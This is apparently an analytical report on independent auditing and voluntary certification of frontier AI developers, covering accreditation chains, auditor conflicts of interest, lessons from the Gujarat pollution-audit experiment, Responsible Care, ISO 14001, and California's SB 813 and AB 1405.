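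| Independence | Does not need the developer's fee, but may face political pressure | Usually lives on fees from the companies it certifies | Answers to members who may work for developers or hope to |
| Legal powers | Can demand records or stop work, if a statute allows it | Has only the powers in its contract | Can expel members, and can do more if a government gives it authority |
| Speed | Slow to hire and to change its rules | Can start soon after signing a contract | Can change its rules as fast as its members agree |

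An agency's main problem is attracting experts. Brundage and colleagues think that a body overseeing such a lucrative industry must pay more than government salaries to compete for talent. An association has the expertise but little power over non-members. For example, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends the AEF-1 standard, under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, but it can't make OpenAI hire an evaluator who follows the standard.

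Governments delegate authority to some private bodies. FINRA, for example, oversees American stockbrokers, and NERC sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. A similar division of labour seems best for AI. Private specialists would examine the developer, and a public authority would appoint them and compel the developer to open its records. But dividing the work makes it easier for each body to blame another when something goes wrong, so Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work.

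### The chain behind an ISO certificate

Most customers know nothing about the certifiers that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, so they rely on a chain of checks. ISO and IEC write the standard, a certifier checks the developer against it, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. In the UK, for example, the national standards body, BSI, also sells certification, and UKAS is the national accreditation body.

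Certifiers must meet standards of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the source of the three-year audit cycle, applies to certifiers of any management system. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems (IEC, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links its competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the newness of the market. An experienced factory auditor may know how to check a quality manual but not how to judge whether a risk assessment for a language model makes sense.

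ISO and IEC did not specify what an auditor of AI management needed to know until July 2025, when they published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers issued certificates in the meantime, including the one Anthropic announced in January 2025. The lack of a specification does not mean that they did the work badly.

UKAS piloted its accreditation process in 2025, and its staff watched certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. UKAS reported that seven certifiers, including Schellman, were close to completing the process and that another twelve had applications in progress. BSI was the first of the seven to finish, as it announced on 17 November (BSI, 2025), and LRQA, also one of the seven, has since gained accreditation. BSI also holds Dutch accreditation and added an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). The pilot is now over, and UKAS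 invites further applications in *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

Each body in this chain checks only the one below it. UKAS checks whether BSI audits competently and impartially, and BSI checks whether the developer manages AI in the way ISO/IEC 42001 requires. That standard lets a company set its own level of safety, so BSI could certify a developer that accepts far too much risk even if UKAS and BSI both did their jobs perfectly.

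### When the developer chooses and pays

Accreditation also leaves the certifier dependent on its clients for income. If the certifier refuses Pellworth a certificate, Pellworth may hire a different one next time. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result helps, but Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficient because an auditor may still think that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

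The size of the temptation depends on how much of the certifier's business comes from one client. Suppose Pellworth accounts for a share *s* of that business and would leave with probability *q* after a refusal. Refusing then costs the certifier an expected *q* × *s* of its business. Granting a certificate that Pellworth does not deserve costs the certifier everything if somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *p*. On financial grounds alone, the certifier does better by being honest only if

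*p* > *q* × *s*.

If *q* is one half, keeping a certifier honest about a client that provides 10% of its business requires a chance of exposure above 5%. For a client that provides half of its business, the chance has to be above 25%. Many certifiers would be honest anyway, but the required chance is higher still where a scandal would not destroy the certifier.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor who measured their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, though the rules were strict on paper. For the private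 audit firms in the study, each audit team needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

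The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions for two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new audit system and assigned each an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched these repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

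Near the end, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported about 85% of the readings there as within the legal limits, but only about 56% were, so they had falsely passed about 29% of all readings. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but the repeat checks found only 19% in that range.

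Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.4). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

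This pattern probably arose because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When a plant was at more than ten times the limit, the regulator did so in more than 70% of cases.

A few very dirty plants account for part of the pollution result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. They introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300.

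### Applying this to a few large developers

The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. A scheme for frontier developers might have five developers and as many assessors, so each client would matter a great deal to its assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that shows the danger by comparing two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

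The advantage of a small market is that a damaged reputation hurts an assessor more. But Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need oversight.

Assignment can also work in a small market, though randomness loses some of its value. If only three assessors are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, Pellworth has an even chance of guessing which it will get. It matters more that Pellworth can't pick or dismiss the assessor. Assignments should also last longer than they did in Gujarat, because an assessor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year for complex audits. Under the California Code of Regulations, companies that report greenhouse gas emissions can use the same verifier for up to six years, and must then wait at least three years before returning to it. For AI,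 three or four years might be long enough for an assessor to learn the programme without growing too attached to the company.

A central fund is easy to set up when only five companies contribute, but it is also easy for one of them to threaten. If OpenAI provided half the money for a voluntary scheme, its departure could close the scheme. A legal duty to contribute would solve this. Without one, developers could pay several years in advance with no right to a refund. The fund also has to pay assessors enough for the work. An assessor who receives $300,000 for an AAL-2 audit that costs $1 million will skip part of it, much as the auditors in Gujarat did.

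The repeat checks may be the most useful feature to copy, because they can apply to individual findings instead of whole companies. Suppose an assessor records 200 findings about Pellworth and five are false. A second team that rechecks 40 of the findings, chosen at random, has about a 68% chance of catching at least one of the false ones.

Repeating an assessment of an AI programme is harder than measuring smoke from the same chimney twice. Two competent assessors can disagree in good faith about a safety case, and the programme may have changed by the time the second team arrives. The certifier should therefore save the relevant records and concentrate on findings that another team can reproduce, such as test scores and attempts to get out of an isolated machine.

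The certifier could also plant faults to test the assessor. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something at random and see whether the person responsible for monitoring it reports the change. An AI certifier could arrange for an engineer at the developer to open a route to the internet from a machine with no model on it, and see whether the assessor finds it. The test fails if the engineer warns the assessor, so as few people as possible should know about it.

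Planted faults would also be a fair basis for an accuracy bonus, since the right answer is known. A bonus for agreeing with a second team on matters of judgement would be a mistake, because it would reward assessors for guessing what their colleagues will say.

Even honest findings may not change a developer's behaviour. The plants in Gujarat responded to a regulator that could impose real penalties, and a certifier has no comparable power unless losing the certificate would be expensive for the developer.

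### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, want to use competition between private regulators to improve oversight. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they propose that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and require the companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which governments would also regulate.

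Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would also work out how its clients should meet the government's goals. For example, the government might accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious harm per training run. To meet that limit, one private regulator could rely on strict isolation and unannounced drills, and another on continuous automated monitoring. Pellworth would choose between them on cost and convenience. Hadfield and Clark argue that such a market would attract money and talent to regulation. They distinguish it from self-regulation because the government, not the company, decides what outcome is acceptable.

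One objection is that Pellworth would choose the most lenient regulator, and that stricter ones would lower their standards to keep their clients. Gujarat's old pollution audit system is evidence for this. The state set the pollution limits, certified the auditors and could remove them, but competition still drove the price of an audit below the cost of the measurements. The comparison is only partial, because those auditors measured pollution and did not write rules, but a private regulator's greater discretion would, if anything, give it more ways to be lenient.

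Hadfield and Clark's answer depends on government supervision. If a private regulator's clients miss the required outcome, the government can remove the regulator from the market. This could work for harms that are frequent and easy to count, such as wrong answers from a medical chatbot, but it works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a lax regulator has five clients, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident every year. The regulator still has about a 60% chance of a clean record after five years. By the time the government could tell that the regulator was lax, the harm would probably have happened.

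In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets will not work in all circumstances, but think governments should move quickly to allow them. For AI development, the government would have to inspect the private regulators' methods as well as their clients' results. This seems necessary, even though it would limit the regulators' freedom to innovate, which was the proposal's main attraction.

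### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which preserves the bill's successive versions, shows that the Attorney General would originally have designated private organisations to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. Legislators later weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then removed it.

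Accounts of California's SB 813 disagree partly because the bill changed so much. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, but its summary still describes a new safety commission that the final text does not create. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the companion law, which California enacted the same day but whose main duties do not start until 2029. The enacted texts of the two laws settle the main questions.

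| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | AI auditors that want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Anyone who audits the controls that a company needs for an AI system or model to comply with state law |
| Who admits them | The Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The same agency, through a registry due by 1 January 2029 |
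| What they submit | Their qualifications, and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use | Contact details, the laws they audit under, any accreditations, a short description of their services, and a procedure that names their standards and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| May the audited company pay them? | Yes, at reasonable market rates, if no payment depends on the result | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |
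| Must developers take part? | No | No, but from 2029 only a registered auditor may carry out an audit of this kind |
| Legal effect | A court may consider the fact that an audit followed a listed standard, but this does not decide the case | No stated effect on the developer's liability; an auditor that breaks the rules may lose its registration |

SB 813 specifies little about what an IVO verifies. It describes an IVO as having expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and identifying the measures and methods for doing so, but it sets no acceptable level of risk and does not require an IVO to audit compliance with state law. It does not clearly cover a development programme as a whole, though the audits it defines can examine a company's internal controls and processes. Much of what an IVO verifies will depend on the standards that the agency identifies with its working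 groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The provision on lawsuits is also weaker than it may sound. If someone sues Pellworth over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording concerns whether an audit took place under a listed standard, and does not require Pellworth to have passed. Pellworth could use the audit to show it was careful, and the plaintiff could presumably use it to show Pellworth knew about a problem.

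IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding, governance and any changes to the information in their applications, but the statute doesn't require them to report what they found. Under AB 1405, too, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must state any important gaps in the auditor's access, which will help the company's board more than the public.

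AB 1405 does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The law does give registered auditors some useful duties. They may not audit systems they helped design, or send anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. They must keep the evidence for their conclusions for at least ten years.

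The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an assessor at Pellworth could apply for a job there as soon as their part in the audit ended. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

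A purely voluntary assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 probably falls outside AB 1405, because the law covers only audits of controls that state law requires. Voluntary schemes will therefore need their own rules on independence. Both laws let the developer choose and pay the assessor, although AB 1, one of the bills introduced in December, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to the largest companies. In January, Brundage and colleagues had called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

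### Too few assessors

Rules for choosing an assessor are of little use if only two are available. Many companies want to audit AI management systems, as the certifiers in the UKAS pilot show, but far fewer people can attack a model's safeguards or judge whether it is hiding its abilities. Some questions also need specialists from other fields, such as biological weapons.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people to study one question. At that rate, covering five such questions at five companies all year would take roughly 150 people. The true number may be lower, because some people could work on several questions at once and automated tools should help. But the estimate leaves out the people who repeat the checks and those who decide on the certificates.

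Many people with the skills to audit AI developers own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding equity in the audited company and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Selling these shares can be difficult because several of the largest developers are or were private companies, whose shares have no open market. As a compromise, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties.

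To enlarge the pool, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and specialist ones in subjects such as security or alignment. They would still let people without accreditation do limited technical work and learn on the job. They think university researchers are especially promising because many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

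Assessors also need enough clients to be independent. In other fields, a common benchmark is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An assessor with five equal clients and no other income gets 20% from each. It would need seven to get below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could take on other kinds of clients. The second option seems safer, as long as the assessor does not sell consulting to the companies it audits.

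Regulation can make the shortage worse. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, put the agency's costs at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 20 auditors had to cover those costs, each auditor would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The enacted scheme may be cheaper, public money may cover part of it, and far more than 20 auditors may register. But a fee near that size would drive out the small non-profits that do much of the best work today.

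The risk of being sued also deters auditors. An auditor that earns $1 million from an audit could face a claim many times larger if its report lowers a developer's share price, so it may sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but they warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

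### An auditor of auditors

American financial auditing faced similar problems after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It decides who may audit them, investigates poor work and imposes fines.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards for auditors, check their work, and withdraw accreditation from those that fall short. The government would approve its standards but not run it, so it could pay competitive salaries and change its methods quickly. A significant part of its board should come from outside both AI development and auditing, to prevent the industry from capturing it. Several governments could appoint board members, so that no single government controls it.

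A PCAOB for AI could choose a finished audit and have a separate team with the same access repeat it. This would go further than accreditation, in which UKAS watches a certifier at work on selected jobs and reviews its procedures. It would also go further than California's registry. The state's agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint, but outsiders who never see an audit report are unlikely to complain about it.

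Such a body would not remove the original conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of America's securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies also went on paying their auditors. A body overseeing AI assessors would do more good if it also assigned them and held the central fund. Developers would resist this, however, and the body's mistakes would do more harm because it controlled so much.

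The small size of the market makes thorough checking affordable. If ten developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating a fifth of the work would cost roughly $2 million a year. Finding people to do it would be harder, because they would come from the same small pool as the assessors. Duflo and colleagues worried that their own repeat checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. They had reduced the risk by using engineering colleges, which could not compete for the same clients. In AI, university teams that do not sell audits could do the repeat checks, as could a government institute such as AISI.

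## Voluntary certification: why developers take part and when it works

Pellworth applied for its certificate because a large customer wanted to see one. No law required it to, so it could have declined and lost the customer. A voluntary scheme therefore has to make applying worth what it costs the developer. To improve safety, it also has to make becoming safer worth the cost, which is harder.

### The developer's choice

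Suppose the customer's contract is worth $10 million to Pellworth and the assessment costs $1 million, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Pellworth gains by applying if

chance of passing × benefit > assessment fee.

It could also spend $4 million on safety before applying, which would give it a 90% chance of passing. That pays only if

rise in the chance of passing × benefit > cost of improving.

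This comparison leaves out the fee because Pellworth pays it either way. The table shows the expected gain from each choice under a lenient assessor and a more discerning one.

| Pellworth's choice | If unimproved programmes pass 70% of the time | If unimproved programmes pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | $0 | $0 |
| Apply without improving | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = $6 million | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = $1 million |
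| Improve, then apply | 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 4 = $4 million | 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 4 = $4 million |

Under the lenient assessor, improving costs $4 million and raises the chance of passing by 20 percentage points, which is worth only $2 million. Pellworth therefore applies without improving, and the scheme changes only Pellworth's marketing. Under the discerning assessor, the same improvement is worth $7 million, so Pellworth makes it. Improving is worth its cost only if unimproved programmes pass less than half the time. The contract, the fee and the cost of improving are the same in both cases, so whether the scheme changes behaviour depends on how accurate the assessment is.

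A strict assessor can still be inaccurate, because accuracy requires recognising good work as well as bad. If an assessor passes 20% of unimproved programmes but only 50% of improved ones, improving is worth only $3 million to Pellworth, so Pellworth won't do it.

Repeated attempts can undo the benefit of an accurate assessment. If Pellworth can keep applying, and each result is independent of the last, it needs five attempts on average to get the certificate without improving its programme. On average, it pays $5 million in fees and comes out $5 million ahead, slightly more than the $4.9 million or so it would gain by improving first. Trying one certifier after another has the same effect, so certifiers have good reason to share their refusals with each other.

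Cihon and colleagues recommend raising the penalty for failure, for example through damage to the applicant's reputation. If a public refusal would cost Pellworth $12 million, improving its programme becomes the better choice even under the lenient assessor, worth $2.8 million compared with $2.4 million for applying without improving. But if a refusal would cost more than $40 million, Pellworth does best not to apply, because even an improved programme has a one-in-ten chance of failing.

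These calculations leave out any value the improvements have for Pellworth. A developer that prevents a break-in avoids the cost of cleaning up after it, so Pellworth may recover part of the $4 million even without a certificate.

### Where the benefit comes from in 2026

The benefit to real developers is the least certain number in this calculation, but most of it probably comes from corporate customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. It became almost compulsory, without any law, because large buyers began to demand it from suppliers.

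Something similar may be starting for AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies on its public registry could display a trustmark for meeting AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. The trustmark makes certified suppliers easier to find, but it doesn't show that buyers reject uncertified ones. Pellworth's customer also has little reason to pay for isolating a research model that the customer will never use.

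Governments buy a great deal of software and could ask for more than a private customer would. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments start requiring audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. The White House later instructed frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, but did not make this a condition of purchase.

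Insurers have gone further, on a small scale. The AIUC-1 certification comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines insurance, audits and certification. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to LRQA, which itself offers AI assessments, certified companies submit their AI agents to an audit of policies, controls and technical safeguards, including thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained the first AIUC-1-backed insurance for AI voice agents, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

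AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while outside auditors collect evidence and write the reports. Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on agents it had wrongly certified. That is an advantage over a certifier that only collects fees, provided AIUC keeps enough of the insurance risk itself.

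Insurance is a poor source of money for preventing rare disasters, however. Suppose Pellworth has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $50 million. Eliminating the risk would save the insurer an average of $50,000 a year, so it has no reason to offer a discount larger than that. With full cover, the saving would be $5 million a year, enough to pay for the improvements in the table. Brundage and colleagues (two of whom work at AIUC) want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks from the frontier companies they buy from. They also want quick decisions on insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies. If ordinary policies exclude AI, specialist cover could become more valuable, as could any certificate needed to get it. However, AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, not for whole development programmes.

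Investors mostly lack the means to reward safety. In a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but this gap would be expected if certificates could help investors and few investors yet relied on them.

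It is hard for a single developer to earn a good reputation in an industry with a bad one. In a 2025 Pew survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes a similar problem in the American chemical industry in the 1980s. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. When an accident at one company damages them all, each company also benefits from the others' efforts to prevent accidents and is tempted to leave that work to them.

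### Certificates that attract the wrong applicants

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI is already a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad and so distrust every seller's claims. A careful developer then can't charge more for its care. Admitting its products' limitations may even hurt it, because regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use the admission, while a rival that discloses little avoids that risk. Certification helps by letting the developer show its weaknesses to an assessor without publishing them all.

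But a certificate that is easy to get can make matters worse, because a dubious company has more to gain from it than a well-known, careful one that people may already trust. Economists call it adverse selection when the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy applicants are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

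If half of all developers are safe and each applies once, the pass rates in Pellworth's example mean that a certificate from the lenient assessor raises the chance that its holder is safe from 50% to only 56%. A certificate from the discerning assessor raises it to 82%.

Edelman applied the test to TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. He used data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a new email address in each web form, counted the messages that followed, and installed programs from websites to check for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained after he controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's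 advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true, because a site could rewrite its privacy policy and go on sending junk mail. One site with a seal, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week to a single test address. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit the volume of email, so the site may have met them all, which would be a case of means-ends decoupling.

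Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' own statements and on complaints from users, and it had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints, and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The problem grew slowly. By Edelman's later measurements, none of the 28 sites with seals in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with seals in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites later benefited from it because users were slow to notice the change. A new AI certificate could follow the same course, so a good record among the first few holders would not show that the scheme was sound.

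A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample, or about 1%, were untrustworthy, though chance alone would produce a number that low about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and few members, while TRUSTe, with its weaker checks, had several times as many members. BBBOnLine later closed to new applicants.

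### Responsible Care, with and without outside audits

The chemical industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's bad reputation. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not say how far pollution had to fall. Companies set their own targets, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001, and reported on their own progress. During the period King and Lenox studied, the association had expelled no members for falling short. A company that did not improve was almost certain to keep its membership, so the simple model predicts that Responsible Care would change little.

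King and Lenox tested this with data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and sector. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly. The second finding is less certain because it was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, although that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier.

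Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study that covered more years. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods to account for the kinds of company that joined. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66, which would still mean about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

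One programme plausibly reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may have adopted the safety practices because these saved them money, and neglected the other practices because nobody enforced them. If so, a weak voluntary scheme for AI would improve what developers already want, such as reliable products and secure model weights, more than it would protect bystanders.

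Responsible Care began requiring third-party certification in 2005, which let researchers study what outside audits added. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they suggest that a weak scheme needs more than an outside auditor.

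### ISO 14001 and clean-air law

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. It too certifies a management system rather than a particular level of pollution. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They first modelled which facilities would join, using each one's size, inspections, emissions and past compliance. They then estimated how certification affected the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that a facility was out of compliance with the law.

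Certification reduced that share by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 14), or an estimated 25 days or so a year. The effect was slightly smaller among facilities with perfect past records, which had less to improve.

The raw figures are much closer together, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the adjustment for who joined, which depends partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to join. That assumption is debatable, since a dirtier plant may find the law harder to obey. Some facilities may also have been certified after most of the months the study measured.

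Other research on ISO 14001 is divided. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the rest. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. Cihon and colleagues read the literature more favourably, and cite work linking certification to real management practices and those practices to better results.

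### What could explain the differences

Potoski and Prakash credit ISO 14001's good name and its outside audits, which make it harder to join and then do nothing. Ford was requiring its suppliers to have the certificate, and one Wisconsin official called it the "gold standard" for its type of programme. Few regulators, however, would have stopped checking a facility because it was certified. Facilities were also more likely to join where the neighbours were better educated or inspectors came more often, which fits the model because a certificate is worth more where people notice it. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

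Outside audits can't be the whole explanation, given what happened to Responsible Care after 2005. By then its members had worked under the codes for 15 years, and those inclined to improve may already have done so. The trade association also required all its members to accept Responsible Care, so membership was little indication of how much a company wanted to improve.

The studies also measured different outcomes. American clean-air law mostly governs equipment, record-keeping and reporting, which a management system can improve fairly directly. Its effect on pollution is less direct. Similarly, an AI certificate might help a developer meet its reporting deadlines long before it makes the developer's models any safer.

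King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists outside pressure, impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules as features of effective programmes.

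Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, so they can watch one another more easily. But regulation had reduced competition between the nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete fiercely. Voluntary AI certification also lacks a regulator as powerful as the nuclear one to take over when persuasion fails. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if the law behind it were weaker.

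### Developers that stay out

In theory, it is fair to presume that a developer without a certificate is unsafe, because the safest developers certify first to set themselves apart. The average quality of the rest then falls, so the best of those certify too, and this continues until only the worst are left. The argument holds only if the assessment is cheap and accurate and the audience understands what a missing certificate means.

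None of this holds for AI yet. A safe developer may stay out because $1 million is too much, because it fears its secrets will leak, or because none of its customers has asked for certification. Cihon and colleagues warn that burdensome assessments drive away applicants who would pass. In Potoski and Prakash's data, facilities that had always complied with the law and facilities that never had each had a predicted chance of about 1% of joining ISO 14001. Facilities that were out of compliance about half the time were the most likely to join, at 1.8%.

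The presumption against uncertified developers becomes fairer as more developers take part. Suppose one developer in five is careless. If 80% of the careful developers and 90% of the careless ones have no certificate, an uncertified developer has a 22% chance of being careless, barely above the 20% for the whole group. If only 5% of the careful developers and 50% of the careless ones have no certificate, the chance is 71%. So if four of five frontier developers had a credible certificate and the fifth gave no good reason for refusing one, customers would be right to worry.

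Suspicion of companies that do not join a programme may also prompt them to improve. King and Lenox found that chemical companies outside Responsible Care improved faster after it began, while members improved no faster than before. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

The case for voluntary schemes rests largely on speed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who advocate certification, argue that by the time a law is in force, the market may already have accepted the next generation of systems and risks. AIUC announced itself in July 2025, and its trustmark was on a public registry within a year. California, by contrast, enacted SB 813 in September 2026 and has until 2028 to set the criteria for admitting assessors. A certifier can also revise its standard without waiting for a legislature, and a certificate can apply across borders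 more easily than a statute can. ISO launched ISO 14001 in 1996, and by 2003 nearly 50,000 facilities in about 118 countries had certificates.

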